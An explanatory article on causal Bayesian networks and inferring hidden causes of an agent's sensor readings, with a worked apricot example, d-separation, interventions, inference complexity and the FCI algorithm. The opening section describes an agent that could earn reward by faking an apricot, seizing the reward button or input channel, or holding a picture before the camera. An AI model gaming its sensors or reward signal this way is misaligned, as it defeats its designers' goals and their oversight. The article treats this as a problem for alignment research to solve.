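# Causal Bayesian networks as a model for identifying unobserved variables in an agent's environment

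## Hidden causes, sensors and causal Bayesian networks

A causal Bayesian network is a mathematical model of how a set of variables influence one another. It consists of a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, and a set of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use these networks to predict what will happen if someone changes something, and to infer what they can't measure from what they can. A robot or piece of software that knows the world only through sensors has to make this second kind of inference. Its input is a camera image or a number on a dial, but the facts that matter to it, or to the people who built it, are usually unseen causes of that input.

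Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, illustrates the gap in *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted explanatory articles. In his example, designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room and a reward signal, which a person watching the plate sends by pressing a button whenever an apricot appears there. As long as this observer presses the button exactly when an apricot is there, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to supply apricots. But the agent can get the reward without supplying an apricot if it can fool the observer with an easily made fake, take over the button, change how a press registers in its input, or seize the input channel itself.

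A sensory goal is defined on what an agent's sensors report, while an environmental goal is defined on the state of the world that causes those reports. People almost always want the agent to have an environmental goal. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a similar example, in which a teacher shows strawberries to a learning system through a webcam. The teacher wants the system to learn a concept of the objects causing the pixels. If it learns a concept of the pixels instead, it might pursue its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam. Taylor et al. (2016) list "generalizable environmental goals" among the eight research topics in their AI alignment agenda.

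Arbital proposes directing the agent "at a particular latent cause of its sense data" rather than at the data themselves. A latent, or hidden, variable is part of the model, but nobody observes its value directly. Statisticians already have a body of theory about latent causes, so Arbital suggests starting from the assumption, made "with some loss of generality", that the environment has the structure of a causal Bayesian network. One would then look for a good way to identify the target variable uniquely during a training phase in which the agent is passive and does not interfere with the signals. One would also need a training method that produces an agent that keeps optimising that variable after its range of actions has grown enough to break the original link between the variable and the sense data. The article adds a toy training problem with widening actions, which nobody had tried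 when it was written. The whole discussion is a few sentences long and includes no algorithm and no estimate of how much generality the assumption loses.

The networks are decades older than the proposal. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, traces them to models of reading comprehension in the late 1970s, in which a reader has to combine expectations about meaning with perceptual evidence. Causal modelling more broadly goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). It names Judea Pearl's *Causality* and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines's *Causation, Prediction, and Search* as two especially influential later books. In the latter, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines set out the axioms that connect causal structure with probability and examined how much of that structure can be learned from data.

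### The apricot network

A small version of Yudkowsky's case shows all the machinery at work. It has four variables, each with the value 1 or 0.

- E is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. This has probability 0.3.
- F is 1 when somebody is holding a picture of an apricot before the camera. This has probability 0.1, independently of E.
- S is the camera's report. It is 1 ("apricot") with probability 0.95 if E or F holds, and with probability 0.02 if neither does.
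- W is a scale under the plate. It registers weight with probability 0.9 if E holds and 0.05 otherwise.

The agent receives S and W, its sensors. E and F are hidden.

The graph has E and F at the top, the sensors S and W at the bottom, and three arrows, which run from E to S, from E to W, and from F to S. It is a directed acyclic graph, which means that its links have a direction and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. A variable's parents are its direct causes, so S has the parents E and F, while W has only E. Its descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. Light and a lens stand between an apricot and a camera's report, and a more detailed graph would include them, but here a single arrow represents the whole mechanism.

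The Markov condition links the probabilities to the graph by requiring that each variable be independent, given its direct causes, of everything it does not affect. For the scale, this means that once we know whether there is an apricot on the plate, the picture and the camera's report give no further information about W.

The condition makes the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values, much simpler to write down. By the ordinary rules of probability, any distribution over four variables satisfies

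P(E, F, S, W) = P(E) · P(F | E) · P(S | E, F) · P(W | E, F, S).

Since E and F are independent, the second factor reduces to P(F). Since E screens the scale off from F and S, the last factor reduces to P(W | E). What remains is one factor per variable, each conditional only on that variable's parents:

P(E, F, S, W) = P(E) · P(F) · P(S | E, F) · P(W | E).

An arbitrary distribution over four two-valued variables takes 15 numbers to specify. The graph reduces this to eight. Because the camera responds in the same way to an apricot, a picture or both, the six numbers listed above are enough, and multiplying them out gives the whole distribution.

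| Hidden state | S=1, W=1 | S=1, W=0 | S=0, W=1 | S=0, W=0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot and picture | 0.025650 | 0.002850 | 0.001350 | 0.000150 |
| Apricot only | 0.230850 | 0.025650 | 0.012150 | 0.001350 |
| Picture only | 0.003325 | 0.063175 | 0.000175 | 0.003325 |
| Neither | 0.000630 | 0.011970 | 0.030870 | 0.586530 |
| Total | 0.260455 | 0.103645 | 0.044545 | 0.591355 |

The modeller who wrote the network can see the whole table, but an agent that only watches its sensors can learn just the bottom row, no matter how long it watches.

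### Reading independences off the graph

The Markov condition implies more independences than it states directly, and a graphical rule called d-separation identifies them. Applying the rule involves finding every path between two variables, regardless of arrow direction, and checking whether each path can carry information. The arrows at each intermediate variable on a path can be arranged in one of three ways.

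In a chain, A → B → C, A and C normally depend on each other, but fixing B makes them independent. Spirtes and colleagues give the example of a child who is exposed to chicken pox at her daycare centre, catches the virus and gets a rash. Once she is infected, whether she gets the rash no longer depends on where she was exposed.

A fork, A ← B → C, behaves the same way. The camera and the scale tend to agree because an apricot sets off both. When an apricot is on the plate, though, the scale registers weight 90% of the time whether or not the camera has reported anything.

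A collider, A → B ← C, does the opposite. Its causes, A and C, are independent, but conditioning on their common effect, B, can make them dependent. For example, apricots and pictures turn up independently, so learning about one gives no information about the other as long as nobody looks at the camera's report. Once the camera reports an apricot, finding out that somebody is holding up a picture makes a real apricot less likely, because the picture could explain the report. Conditioning on something further downstream, such as a log of the camera's reports, can also create this dependence.

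A general rule combines these cases. A set of variables Z blocks a path if Z contains a chain or fork variable on the path, or if the path has a collider and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, Z d-separates them, and the Markov condition guarantees that they are independent given Z. For example, the only path between the picture (F) and the scale (W) is F → S ← E → W, which has a collider at S, so F and W are independent. Conditioning on S makes them dependent, since a picture would account for the camera's report and leave less reason to expect any weight on the plate. Conditioning on E as well blocks the path again.

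Every independence that the apricot graph implies involves E or F. The two sensors, S and W, are not independent of each other. An agent that observes only these sensors therefore has no implied independence to check, and it cannot confirm the graph by testing independences.

The Markov condition never implies that two variables are dependent. An arrow from E to W allows them to be dependent but doesn't require it. If the scale were broken and registered weight 5% of the time whatever the value of E, E and W would be independent and the network would still satisfy the condition. Faithfulness is the further assumption that the only independences in the data are those the graph implies. Inferring a missing arrow from an observed independence requires this assumption, which can fail, for example when two influences cancel exactly.

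### Seeing and setting

So far nothing has made the network *causal*. The factorisation would be equally valid if the arrows were only a convenient bookkeeping device. What gives them causal meaning is a rule for interventions. To intervene on a variable X, written do(X=x), is to set it to x from outside, which cuts X off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism as it was. In the formula, one deletes the factor for X and puts the chosen value wherever X appears in the others. Suppose somebody presses a thumb on the scale until it registers:

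P(E, F, S | do(W=1)) = P(E) · P(F) · P(S | E, F).

Leaning on the scale to set W to 1 leaves the probability of an apricot at 0.3, because setting a variable gives an observer no information about its causes. Observing that the scale registers weight does give such information. Of the 0.305 probability that W is 1, the apricot cases account for 0.27, so the observation raises the probability of an apricot to about 0.885.

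Under the standard definition, a network is causal if this shortened product gives the right distribution for every possible intervention. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, by Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, starts from this definition. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out that a Bayesian network is therefore causal only with respect to a specified collection of interventional distributions, and that the definition adds nothing mathematically to that of an ordinary Bayesian network. Calling a network causal does, however, assert that the world responds to interventions as the formula predicts.

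The same rule quantifies Yudkowsky's worry. The camera reports an apricot with probability 0.95 whether the agent places an apricot on the plate, do(E=1), or holds up a picture of one, do(F=1). An agent whose goal is defined on S therefore has no reason to prefer the apricot to the picture, while an agent whose goal is defined on E does.

Two networks can give the same probabilities for every observation but different probabilities for the results of interventions. For example, we can reverse one arrow in the apricot network so that W points at E. To keep the distribution the same, we set the probability that W is 1 to 0.305, and the probability that E is 1 to 0.885 when W is 1 and 0.043 when W is 0 (rounded). These figures come from the table, so the new network reproduces all sixteen of its entries. Even somebody who could see E and F couldn't tell the two networks apart by passive observation.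 But in the new network the scale's reading is a cause of apricots, so pressing a thumb on the scale would raise the probability of an apricot from 0.3 to 0.885.

This happens because P(E) · P(W | E) and P(W) · P(E | W) are two ways of writing the same joint probability. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, work through the three-variable version. The networks a → b → c, a ← b ← c and a ← b → c all imply that a and c are independent given b, and the parameters of any one of them determine the parameters of the others. The collider a → b ← c instead implies that a and c are independent when b is not given, and no other network is equivalent to it. Their general theorem is that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders between unlinked variables. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the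 graphical models program* (2026) also credits Frydenberg with the result. Under the theorem, the link between E and W in the apricot network can point either way, but the two arrows into S are fixed because reversing either would destroy the collider.

Verma and Pearl describe equivalent models as "experimentally indistinguishable", which can easily mislead. Their formal definition compares probability distributions under observation, and an experimenter who can set a variable may well be able to tell the models apart. Here the agent could do so without seeing the plate, by pressing the scale and watching the camera. The camera would keep reporting apricots at its usual rate of about 36% if E causes W, but the rate would rise to about 85% if W causes E.

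### What the sensors leave open

Most of the results so far depend on having the right variables in the model. Spirtes and colleagues call a set of variables causally sufficient when every common cause of two or more of them is in the set or has the same value throughout the population. The four apricot variables are causally sufficient by construction, but the two sensors alone are not, because E causes both and is not in the set. The book does not assume that the Markov condition holds for sets that are not causally sufficient.

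A modeller who ignored the gap and worked only from the bottom row of the table could fit the data perfectly with a single arrow from S to W, setting the probability that the scale registers weight to 0.715 when the camera reports an apricot and 0.070 when it does not. The model would then predict that forcing the camera to report an apricot makes the scale register weight 71.5% of the time. In fact, the scale would still register weight 30.5% of the time, because the association between the two sensors comes entirely from the apricot.

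Putting the hidden variable back does not settle its probabilities either. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and assumptions fix it, either uniquely or up to some stated ambiguity. The bottom row contains four numbers that must add up to 1, so only three are independent, while the network has six unknown probabilities, and quite different values fit. Suppose apricots are present 30.5% of the time, pictures are as common as before, and the scale is perfect, but the camera is worse than before. It reports an apricot with probability about 0.854 when there is an apricot or a picture and about 0.071 when there is neither. The sensors would then produce the same readings at exactly the same rates. Other ambiguities are harmless. For example, if the labels 0 and 1 on E are exchanged and the other entries are adjusted to match, the model describes the same world under different names.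 Extra sensors or further assumptions can reduce the first kind of ambiguity, but only information about what the labels mean can rule out a relabelling, because it leaves every sensor reading unchanged.

"Identifying" a hidden variable can therefore mean several things, and a method that achieves one of them may do nothing for the rest.

*What value does the variable have?* Suppose the agent knows the graph and all six probabilities, the camera reports an apricot, and the scale registers nothing. The agent can then use the table to calculate the probability that E is 1 given these readings.

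To determine whether a hidden variable exists, an agent with readings from two sensors but no causal graph must decide whether something unseen affects both sensors or one sensor affects the other. It cannot tell which by passively observing only those two sensors.

A learner might infer that S and W have a two-valued common cause and estimate its probabilities correctly, yet have no grounds for identifying that cause as the presence of an apricot. The cause might instead be the presence of any orange object heavy enough to move the scale. These two variables could coincide perfectly in the training data, but if a goal were attached to the wrong one, a stone painted orange would satisfy it.

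## Inferring the hidden state when the network is known

When the camera reports an apricot, an agent that knows the graph and its six probabilities can work out how likely it is that one is really there. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(E=1 | S=1) = P(E=1) · P(S=1 | E=1) / P(S=1) = 0.285 / 0.3641 ≈ 0.78.

The numerator is 0.3 × 0.95, the probability that there is an apricot and the camera reports it. The denominator is the probability of a report from any cause. Most of the remaining doubt comes from pictures, which account for 0.0665 of the 0.0791 probability that the camera wrongly reports an apricot. Misfires account for the rest.

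Adding the scale is easier with odds. Before any reading, the odds of an apricot are 3 to 7. The camera reports an apricot with probability 0.95 if there is one and 0.113 if there isn't, so its report multiplies the odds by about 8.4. The scale registers weight with probability 0.9 if there is an apricot and 0.05 if there isn't, which multiplies the odds by 18. We can multiply the two factors because the sensors are independent given E. The table gives the results for several combinations of evidence.

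| What the agent knows | Probability of an apricot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| Camera reports an apricot | 0.78 |
| Camera reports an apricot, scale registers weight | 0.98 |
| Camera reports an apricot, scale registers nothing | 0.27 |
| Camera reports an apricot, somebody is holding up a picture | 0.30 |
| Camera reports an apricot, nobody is holding up a picture | 0.95 |

### Explaining away

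The picture in the last two rows is a hidden variable, so the agent would have to learn about it from somebody in the room. With a picture in front of it, the camera reports an apricot 95% of the time whatever is on the plate. Once the agent knows about the picture, the report therefore carries no information about E, and the probability returns to 0.30. Pearl calls this pattern explaining away and notes that it is hard to reproduce in systems built from if-then rules, because there is no natural way to weaken a rule such as "if the camera reports an apricot, believe in the apricot" when the agent learns of another possible cause.

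People seem to find the pattern easy. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, asked subjects to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may have a cold or be allergic to a cat. Most subjects judged a cold about as likely as not. They lowered that estimate when Harry noticed small paw prints on the furniture, and raised it again when he heard a small dog bark, since the dog could have left the prints. Exact calculation with the example network that accompanies the study gives probabilities of a cold of 0.52, then 0.27, then 0.45. The subjects revised their estimates in the right directions, though they hardly ever used numbers.

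Explaining away depends on how the causes combine. For two independent causes that are each either present or absent, a theorem by Henrion and Druzdzel compares two products. The first is the probability of the effect when both causes are present times its probability when neither is. The second is the product of its probabilities with each cause alone. If the first is smaller, then once the effect is observed, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely. For the camera the products are 0.019 and 0.9025, so explaining away is strong. It reverses when an effect usually needs both causes but occasionally happens without them. Suppose a safe always opens when two people both turn their keys, and a faulty lock lets it open 1% of the time otherwise. The products are then 0.01 and 0.0001, so once the safe is open, learning that one person turned a key makes it more likely that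 the other did too.

### When the agent holds up the picture

As the previous section showed, the agent can raise the probability of a report to 0.95 either by placing an apricot on the plate, do(E=1), or by holding up a picture, do(F=1). The first action makes it certain that an apricot is on the plate, while the second leaves that probability at 0.30. The model therefore distinguishes between causing the report and causing an apricot to be on the plate.

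This keeps the agent from being fooled by its own trick only if it includes its action in the evidence. An agent that holds up the picture and then applies Bayes' rule to the report alone will assign probability 0.78 to there being an apricot. If it also conditions on F=1, the probability stays at 0.30.

### Keeping track over time

Apricots come and go, so one calculation is soon out of date. A dynamic Bayesian network handles change by including a copy of each variable for every time step. A transition model gives the probability of the next state given the current one, and a sensor model gives the probability of each reading given the state. The agent then repeats two operations. It predicts by averaging the transition model over its current beliefs:

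P(Eₜ₊₁ | readings up to t) = Σₑ P(Eₜ₊₁ | Eₜ=e) · P(Eₜ=e | readings up to t).

It then multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability of the new reading in that state and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that E keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.95, that whether a picture is present is independent from step to step, and that the agent has only the camera. After one report, its belief that there is an apricot on the plate is 0.783. Its prediction for the next step is 0.95 × 0.783 + 0.05 × 0.217, or about 0.755. If the camera is then blank, the belief falls to about 0.15, because a blank has probability 0.05 with an apricot on the plate and 0.887 without one.

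How much the agent learns from a repeated report depends on the assumption about pictures. Suppose the apricot never moves and the camera reports it twice in a row. If pictures come and go at random between readings, the second report is nearly as informative as the first, and the belief rises to 0.97. If a picture present at the start stays there, the second report raises the belief only from 0.78 to 0.81. Further reports would hardly change it, because a picture taped to the lens would produce them all. In this case the agent also has to track E and F together, since what it has learned about the picture affects how it should interpret the next report.

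An agent that acts needs a model of its actions as well. The standard framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward for each action in each state, a set of observations, and a function that gives the probability of each observation after an action leads to a state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, divide the agent into a state estimator and a policy. The estimator maintains a belief state, which is a probability distribution b over the states of the world. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

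b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / P(o | a, b),

where T is the transition function and O the observation function. This is the same predict-and-update step, with the agent's action now included in both parts. The policy then chooses an action on the basis of b.

Their example is a row of four squares with a goal in the third. The other three look identical, and the agent starts out equally likely to be in any of them. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, but a move into a wall leaves it where it is. If the agent moves east and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities it assigns to being in squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although these squares look the same, the agent can infer from its movements and from not seeing the goal that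 it is probably at the eastern end.

Given a correctly computed belief state, the agent can discard its history, because its past actions and observations add no further information about the current state. It can't safely replace the belief state with a single best guess, though, because the best action may depend on how unsure it is. A robot that is 51% confident of its location might do well to stop and read a sign, while one that is 99% confident should keep going. The agent can value such information-gathering actions by how they change its later beliefs and, through them, its later rewards, so the framework needs no special category for them.

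### How much exact inference costs

With four variables we can add up the entries of a table, but the number of entries doubles with each further two-valued variable. Variable elimination avoids building the table. To find the probability of an apricot when both sensors respond, one needs to sum over F, and F appears in only two factors:

P(E) · P(W=1 | E) · Σ_F P(F) · P(S=1 | E, F).

The inner sum is 0.95 for one value of E and 0.113 for the other. Once we have stored these two numbers, the rest of the calculation doesn't involve F.

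The general procedure removes one hidden variable at a time. It multiplies together the factors that mention the variable, sums over the variable's values, and puts the resulting table back among the factors. Peyrard, Cros and colleagues (2015), in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models*, explain what determines how many operations each removal takes. The new table covers every remaining variable that shared a factor with the removed one, so it links these neighbours to one another. If each variable has at most K values and the removed variable has m neighbours, the step takes on the order of Kᵐ⁺¹ operations.

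The order of removal can greatly affect the size of the tables. If every variable has two values and a hub is linked to 30 others that are not linked to each other, removing the hub first creates a table with 2³⁰ entries, more than a billion. Removing the others first never creates a table with more than two entries. The treewidth of a graph measures the difficulty under the best order. It is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is removed, with the order chosen to keep this number as small as possible. To find the treewidth of a Bayesian network, we first link any two parents that share a child and then ignore the directions of the arrows. The apricot network has treewidth 2, because E, F and S form a triangle.

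The difficulty of exact inference therefore depends on how densely the variables are connected, and Peyrard and colleagues stress that having many variables need not be an obstacle. In a chain of hidden states with one reading each, the number of operations grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. A hundred steps of the apricot's history allow 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of E, but elimination finds the most probable one in only a few hundred operations.

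Inference is much harder when sensors have many causes. If a camera's report depends on twenty hidden variables, joining the parents links all twenty to one another, and the treewidth is at least 20. Interactions over time have a similar effect. In one model that Peyrard and colleagues use, a pest spreads between neighbouring fields on a grid, and inspectors sometimes miss it and sometimes raise false alarms. Fields that begin independent soon become dependent, so an exact belief state needs a probability for every combination of infected and clean fields, or 2¹⁰⁰ combinations for 100 fields. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller therefore treat full belief states as intractable in large problems, and point to work in which an approximate belief state stays fairly close to the true one.

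A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. As Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that was fast on every network would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems for which none are known. The proof encodes a logical formula as a network. Each proposition is represented by a coin flip, and additional variables compute whether the formula is true. The last variable has a nonzero probability of being true only if some combination of truth values satisfies the formula.

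*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) shows that no algorithm can perform inference on arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This hypothesis is a conjecture, stronger than P ≠ NP, about how long certain logical problems take to solve. The result does not rule out efficient algorithms that exploit some other feature of a particular class of networks.

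Approximating the answer is also hard in the worst case. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probability of a hidden variable given the evidence is NP-hard, whether the permitted error is a fixed amount (less than a half) or a fixed proportion of the answer. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, randomized algorithms don't avoid this difficulty.

The same two researchers later found a large exception. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997), they trace the hardness to networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. According to Huggins, their randomised algorithm is fast when no value of a variable is vastly more probable under one setting of its parents than under another. In the apricot network, the largest ratio between two such probabilities is 0.95 to 0.02, or 47.5. If the camera never gave a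 false alarm, the ratio would be infinite. A near-perfect sensor gives the agent better information, but it moves the network away from the cases in which the algorithm is guaranteed to be fast.

These results concern the worst case, and practitioners routinely use approximations on networks that are too dense for elimination. Some methods draw random samples from the model, while others replace the network with a simpler one of low treewidth and solve that exactly. According to Peyrard and colleagues, the low-treewidth methods can be accurate and take much less time than sampling.

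### Do people infer hidden causes this way?

People face a version of the agent's problem whenever they see and hear something at once. Combining a flash and a noise gives a better estimate of location if both come from one object, but worse estimates if they come from two. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people deal with uncertainty about the number of objects as Bayes' rule prescribes.

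The model contains two small causal networks. In one, a single hidden position causes both the visual and the auditory reading. In the other, each reading has its own hidden position. The observer starts with a probability that the readings have a common cause and updates it from the distance between them. It then finds the best location estimate under each network and averages the two estimates, weighted by each network's probability.

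Nineteen students each saw brief flashes and heard brief bursts of noise, separately or together, at five positions from 10 degrees left of centre to 10 degrees right. They pressed one button for where they had seen the flash and another for where they had heard the sound. The researchers excluded a twentieth student, who could barely locate the sounds. The model has four free parameters: the sensory noise in vision, the sensory noise in hearing, a tendency to expect things straight ahead, and the prior probability of a common cause. It accounted for 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies. When the researchers fitted the parameters to half of the data and tested them on the other half, the model accounted for 96%.

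In the fitted model, hearing was about four times as noisy as vision, and the average initial probability of a common cause was 0.28. With the average fitted values, that probability rises to 0.39 when both readings are straight ahead and falls to 0.14 when the sound seems to come from 20 degrees to the side. As the readings move apart, the observer shifts gradually from combining the signals to separating them.

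The causal inference model also predicted individual subjects' responses better than its rivals did. A model that always merges the two signals did by far the worst. One that never merges them did much better, which makes sense because the flash shifted the perceived noise only modestly, but it still did clearly worse than causal inference.

A more demanding test used data from an earlier experiment, in which subjects also said on each trial whether the flash and the noise had a common cause. The model explained 72% of the variance in these answers. It also reproduced the odd finding that when subjects judged the causes to be separate, they placed the noise further from the flash than it really was. Körding and colleagues attribute this to selection. Hearing is imprecise, and people mostly infer two causes on trials where the noise happened to seem far from the flash.

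This is good evidence that people's answers match the pattern that inference over hidden causes produces. It is weaker evidence that they infer the causes *correctly*, because the researchers chose the noise levels and prior probabilities to fit the behaviour. The researchers also caution that the nervous system need not be optimal in every situation.

Earlier studies of how people judge the direction in which they are moving had suggested that, contrary to the model, they combine what they see with what they feel however much the two disagree. De Winkel, Katliar and Bülthoff (2017), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Heading Estimation*, varied the motion and found support for causal inference, with people tolerating less disagreement when the motion lasted longer. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, used brain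 imaging during a task with lights and sounds. Activity in visual and auditory areas matched location estimates that assume separate causes, while activity in the posterior intraparietal sulcus, further up the processing hierarchy, matched estimates that assume a common cause. Activity matched the full causal inference calculation only at the top of the hierarchy.

### What the agent has to know beforehand

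Every calculation in this section takes the variables, the graph and the probabilities as given. Kaelbling and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they define planning as starting from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". The observer in Körding and colleagues' study cannot infer three sources, because its model allows only one or two.

If the model is wrong, Bayes' rule still returns a definite number. Suppose the designers never thought of pictures and told the agent that the camera gives a false alarm 2% of the time. After a report, the agent would believe in the apricot with probability 0.95, when the right answer is 0.78. Or suppose they included pictures but assumed people hold them up 10% of the time, when the true rate is 40%. The agent would still answer 0.78, but the right answer would be 0.51. In both cases, an agent that counted the reports could at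 least notice that something was wrong, since the camera would report apricots more often than the agent's model predicts.

Other mistakes do not show up in the readings. The previous section described a second set of probabilities for the same graph, with a perfect scale and a worse camera. It produces every combination of readings exactly as often as the original, so no number of further readings from these two sensors would show the agent which set is right. But the two sets give different probabilities that an apricot is on the plate. When the camera reports an apricot and the scale registers nothing, the original gives 0.27 and the alternative gives 0. When the scale registers weight and the camera is blank, the original gives 0.30 and the alternative gives 1.

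## Detecting a hidden common cause from patterns of dependence

An agent with no causal graph can't calculate the probability of an apricot, because it doesn't know that its sensors share an unseen cause. It can observe only that they tend to respond together. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for reasoning from such coincidences in *The Direction of Time* (1956). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, then either one causes the other or both have an earlier common cause. The common cause makes each event more likely. It also screens them off from each other, which means they are independent both when it is present and when it is absent.

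In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe sometimes fall ill on the same night. They usually eat together, and the food is sometimes tainted. With the Encyclopedia's numbers, the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Even when both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is only 0.88. The correlation is evidence that a common cause exists, but it doesn't establish that the cause occurred on any particular night.

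The principle follows from the Markov condition. If two variables are dependent, some path between them has no collider. If neither causes the other, the arrows on that path can't all point the same way, so the path contains a fork, and the variable at the fork is a common cause. The Encyclopedia cautions against treating this as a proof, because the usual justification of the Markov condition already assumes that causally unrelated influences are independent.

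Elliott Sober's best-known counterexample is that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other, though nobody thinks they share a cause. The usual reply is that successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution, so the pattern isn't a probabilistic correlation. But this reply might also rule out the theatre troupe, because an actor who is ill today will probably be ill tomorrow, so successive days aren't independent either. The problem matters for an agent because its readings nearly always form a time series, and two sensors that drift upwards as they age will look as though they share a cause.

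Even where the principle applies, the agent can't tell from the camera and scale readings alone whether the two share a cause or one affects the other, as the first section showed. It might be able to tell if it also has readings of other variables.

### Four variables that need a fifth

Suppose the agent gains two sensors. One shows whether somebody is holding up a picture, and the other whether somebody's thumb is on the scale. The agent now receives four variables:

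- A, whether there is a picture
- B, the camera's report
- C, the scale's reading
- D, whether there is a thumb

The agent sees only four streams of ones and zeros. We keep the earlier probabilities and add a thumb that is present 10% of the time, independently of everything else. The scale registers weight with probability 0.9 if it has an apricot or a thumb on it, and 0.05 if it has neither. After watching for a long time, the agent finds the following rates.

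| Pair | What the agent observes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Camera reports an apricot 95% of the time with a picture, 30% without | Dependent |
| B and C | Scale registers weight 73% of the time when the camera reports an apricot, 15% when it doesn't | Dependent |
| C and D | Scale registers weight 90% of the time with a thumb, 31% without | Dependent |
| A and C | Scale registers weight 36% of the time with or without a picture | Independent |
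| B and D | Camera reports an apricot 36% of the time with or without a thumb | Independent |
| A and D | Thumb present 10% of the time with or without a picture | Independent |

Assuming faithfulness, an acyclic graph over these four variables can't have an arrow between A and C, B and D, or A and D, because an arrow would make the two variables it connects dependent. This leaves three possible links, A–B, B–C and C–D. The graph needs all three because no other path could produce the dependences between these pairs.

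A and C are both linked to B, yet they are independent. If B were the middle of a chain or a fork, A and C would be dependent, so B must be a collider, A → B ← C. B and D are also independent and both linked to C, so C must be a collider too, B → C ← D.

But the link between B and C can't point both ways in an acyclic graph, so no such graph over A, B, C and D alone gives this pattern.

A hidden variable L that causes both B and C resolves the conflict:

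A → B ← L → C ← D.

B and C now depend on each other through the fork at L, which is the apricot. The collider at B blocks the path from A to C, the collider at C blocks the path from B to D, and both colliders block the path from A to D. This matches the pattern in the table.

Conditioning on a collider should create a dependence, so the agent can check the colliders against its data. It finds a dependence between the picture and the scale reading. When the camera reports an apricot, the scale registers weight 36% of the time if there is a picture and 86% of the time if there isn't.

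*Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013) uses the same pattern as an example. If the data have no selection bias, every acyclic graph that fits the pattern contains a hidden common cause of B and C. Selection bias arises when the variables affect which cases get recorded. Suppose glare affects only the camera and vibration affects only the scale, but the system saves a reading only when there is glare or vibration. Glare and vibration will then be dependent in the saved data, and so will the camera and the scale, even though nothing causes both. Even when selection bias is possible, the pattern still implies that B doesn't cause C and C doesn't cause B.

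The agent needs both the picture and the thumb to detect the hidden common cause. Each is linked to one of the two sensors and independent of the other sensor. With only the picture, the agent could have concluded that the camera doesn't affect the scale, but it couldn't have ruled out that the scale affects the camera.

### The Fast Causal Inference algorithm

In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure called Fast Causal Inference (FCI). FCI takes a list of which observed variables are independent of one another given which sets of other observed variables, and in practice this list comes from statistical tests. Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2012) break the algorithm into five steps in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*.

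1. Link every pair of variables and put a circle, meaning "unknown", at both ends of each link. Test each pair for independence, first on its own and then given larger and larger sets of its neighbours. If some set makes the pair independent, delete the link and record the set.
2. Find every trio X–Y–Z in which X and Z are not linked. If Y is not in the set that separated X from Z, then Y is a collider, so put arrowheads at Y on both links.
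3. Test the surviving links again with a wider choice of sets. When some variables are hidden, separating a pair can require conditioning on variables that are not neighbours of either.
4. Turn all the ends back into circles and repeat step 2 with the links that remain.
5. Apply a fixed list of orientation rules until none of them changes anything.

In the example, step 1 deletes three of the six links, and the separating set is empty each time. B and C are therefore colliders, and the link between them receives an arrowhead at each end. The later steps leave this result unchanged:

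A o→ B ↔ C ←o D.

In a partial ancestral graph, assuming no selection bias, an arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end of the link. A tail, the plain end of an arrow, means that the variable there does cause the other, perhaps indirectly. A circle means that the independences don't determine whether it does. A missing link means that the two variables are independent given some set of observed variables.

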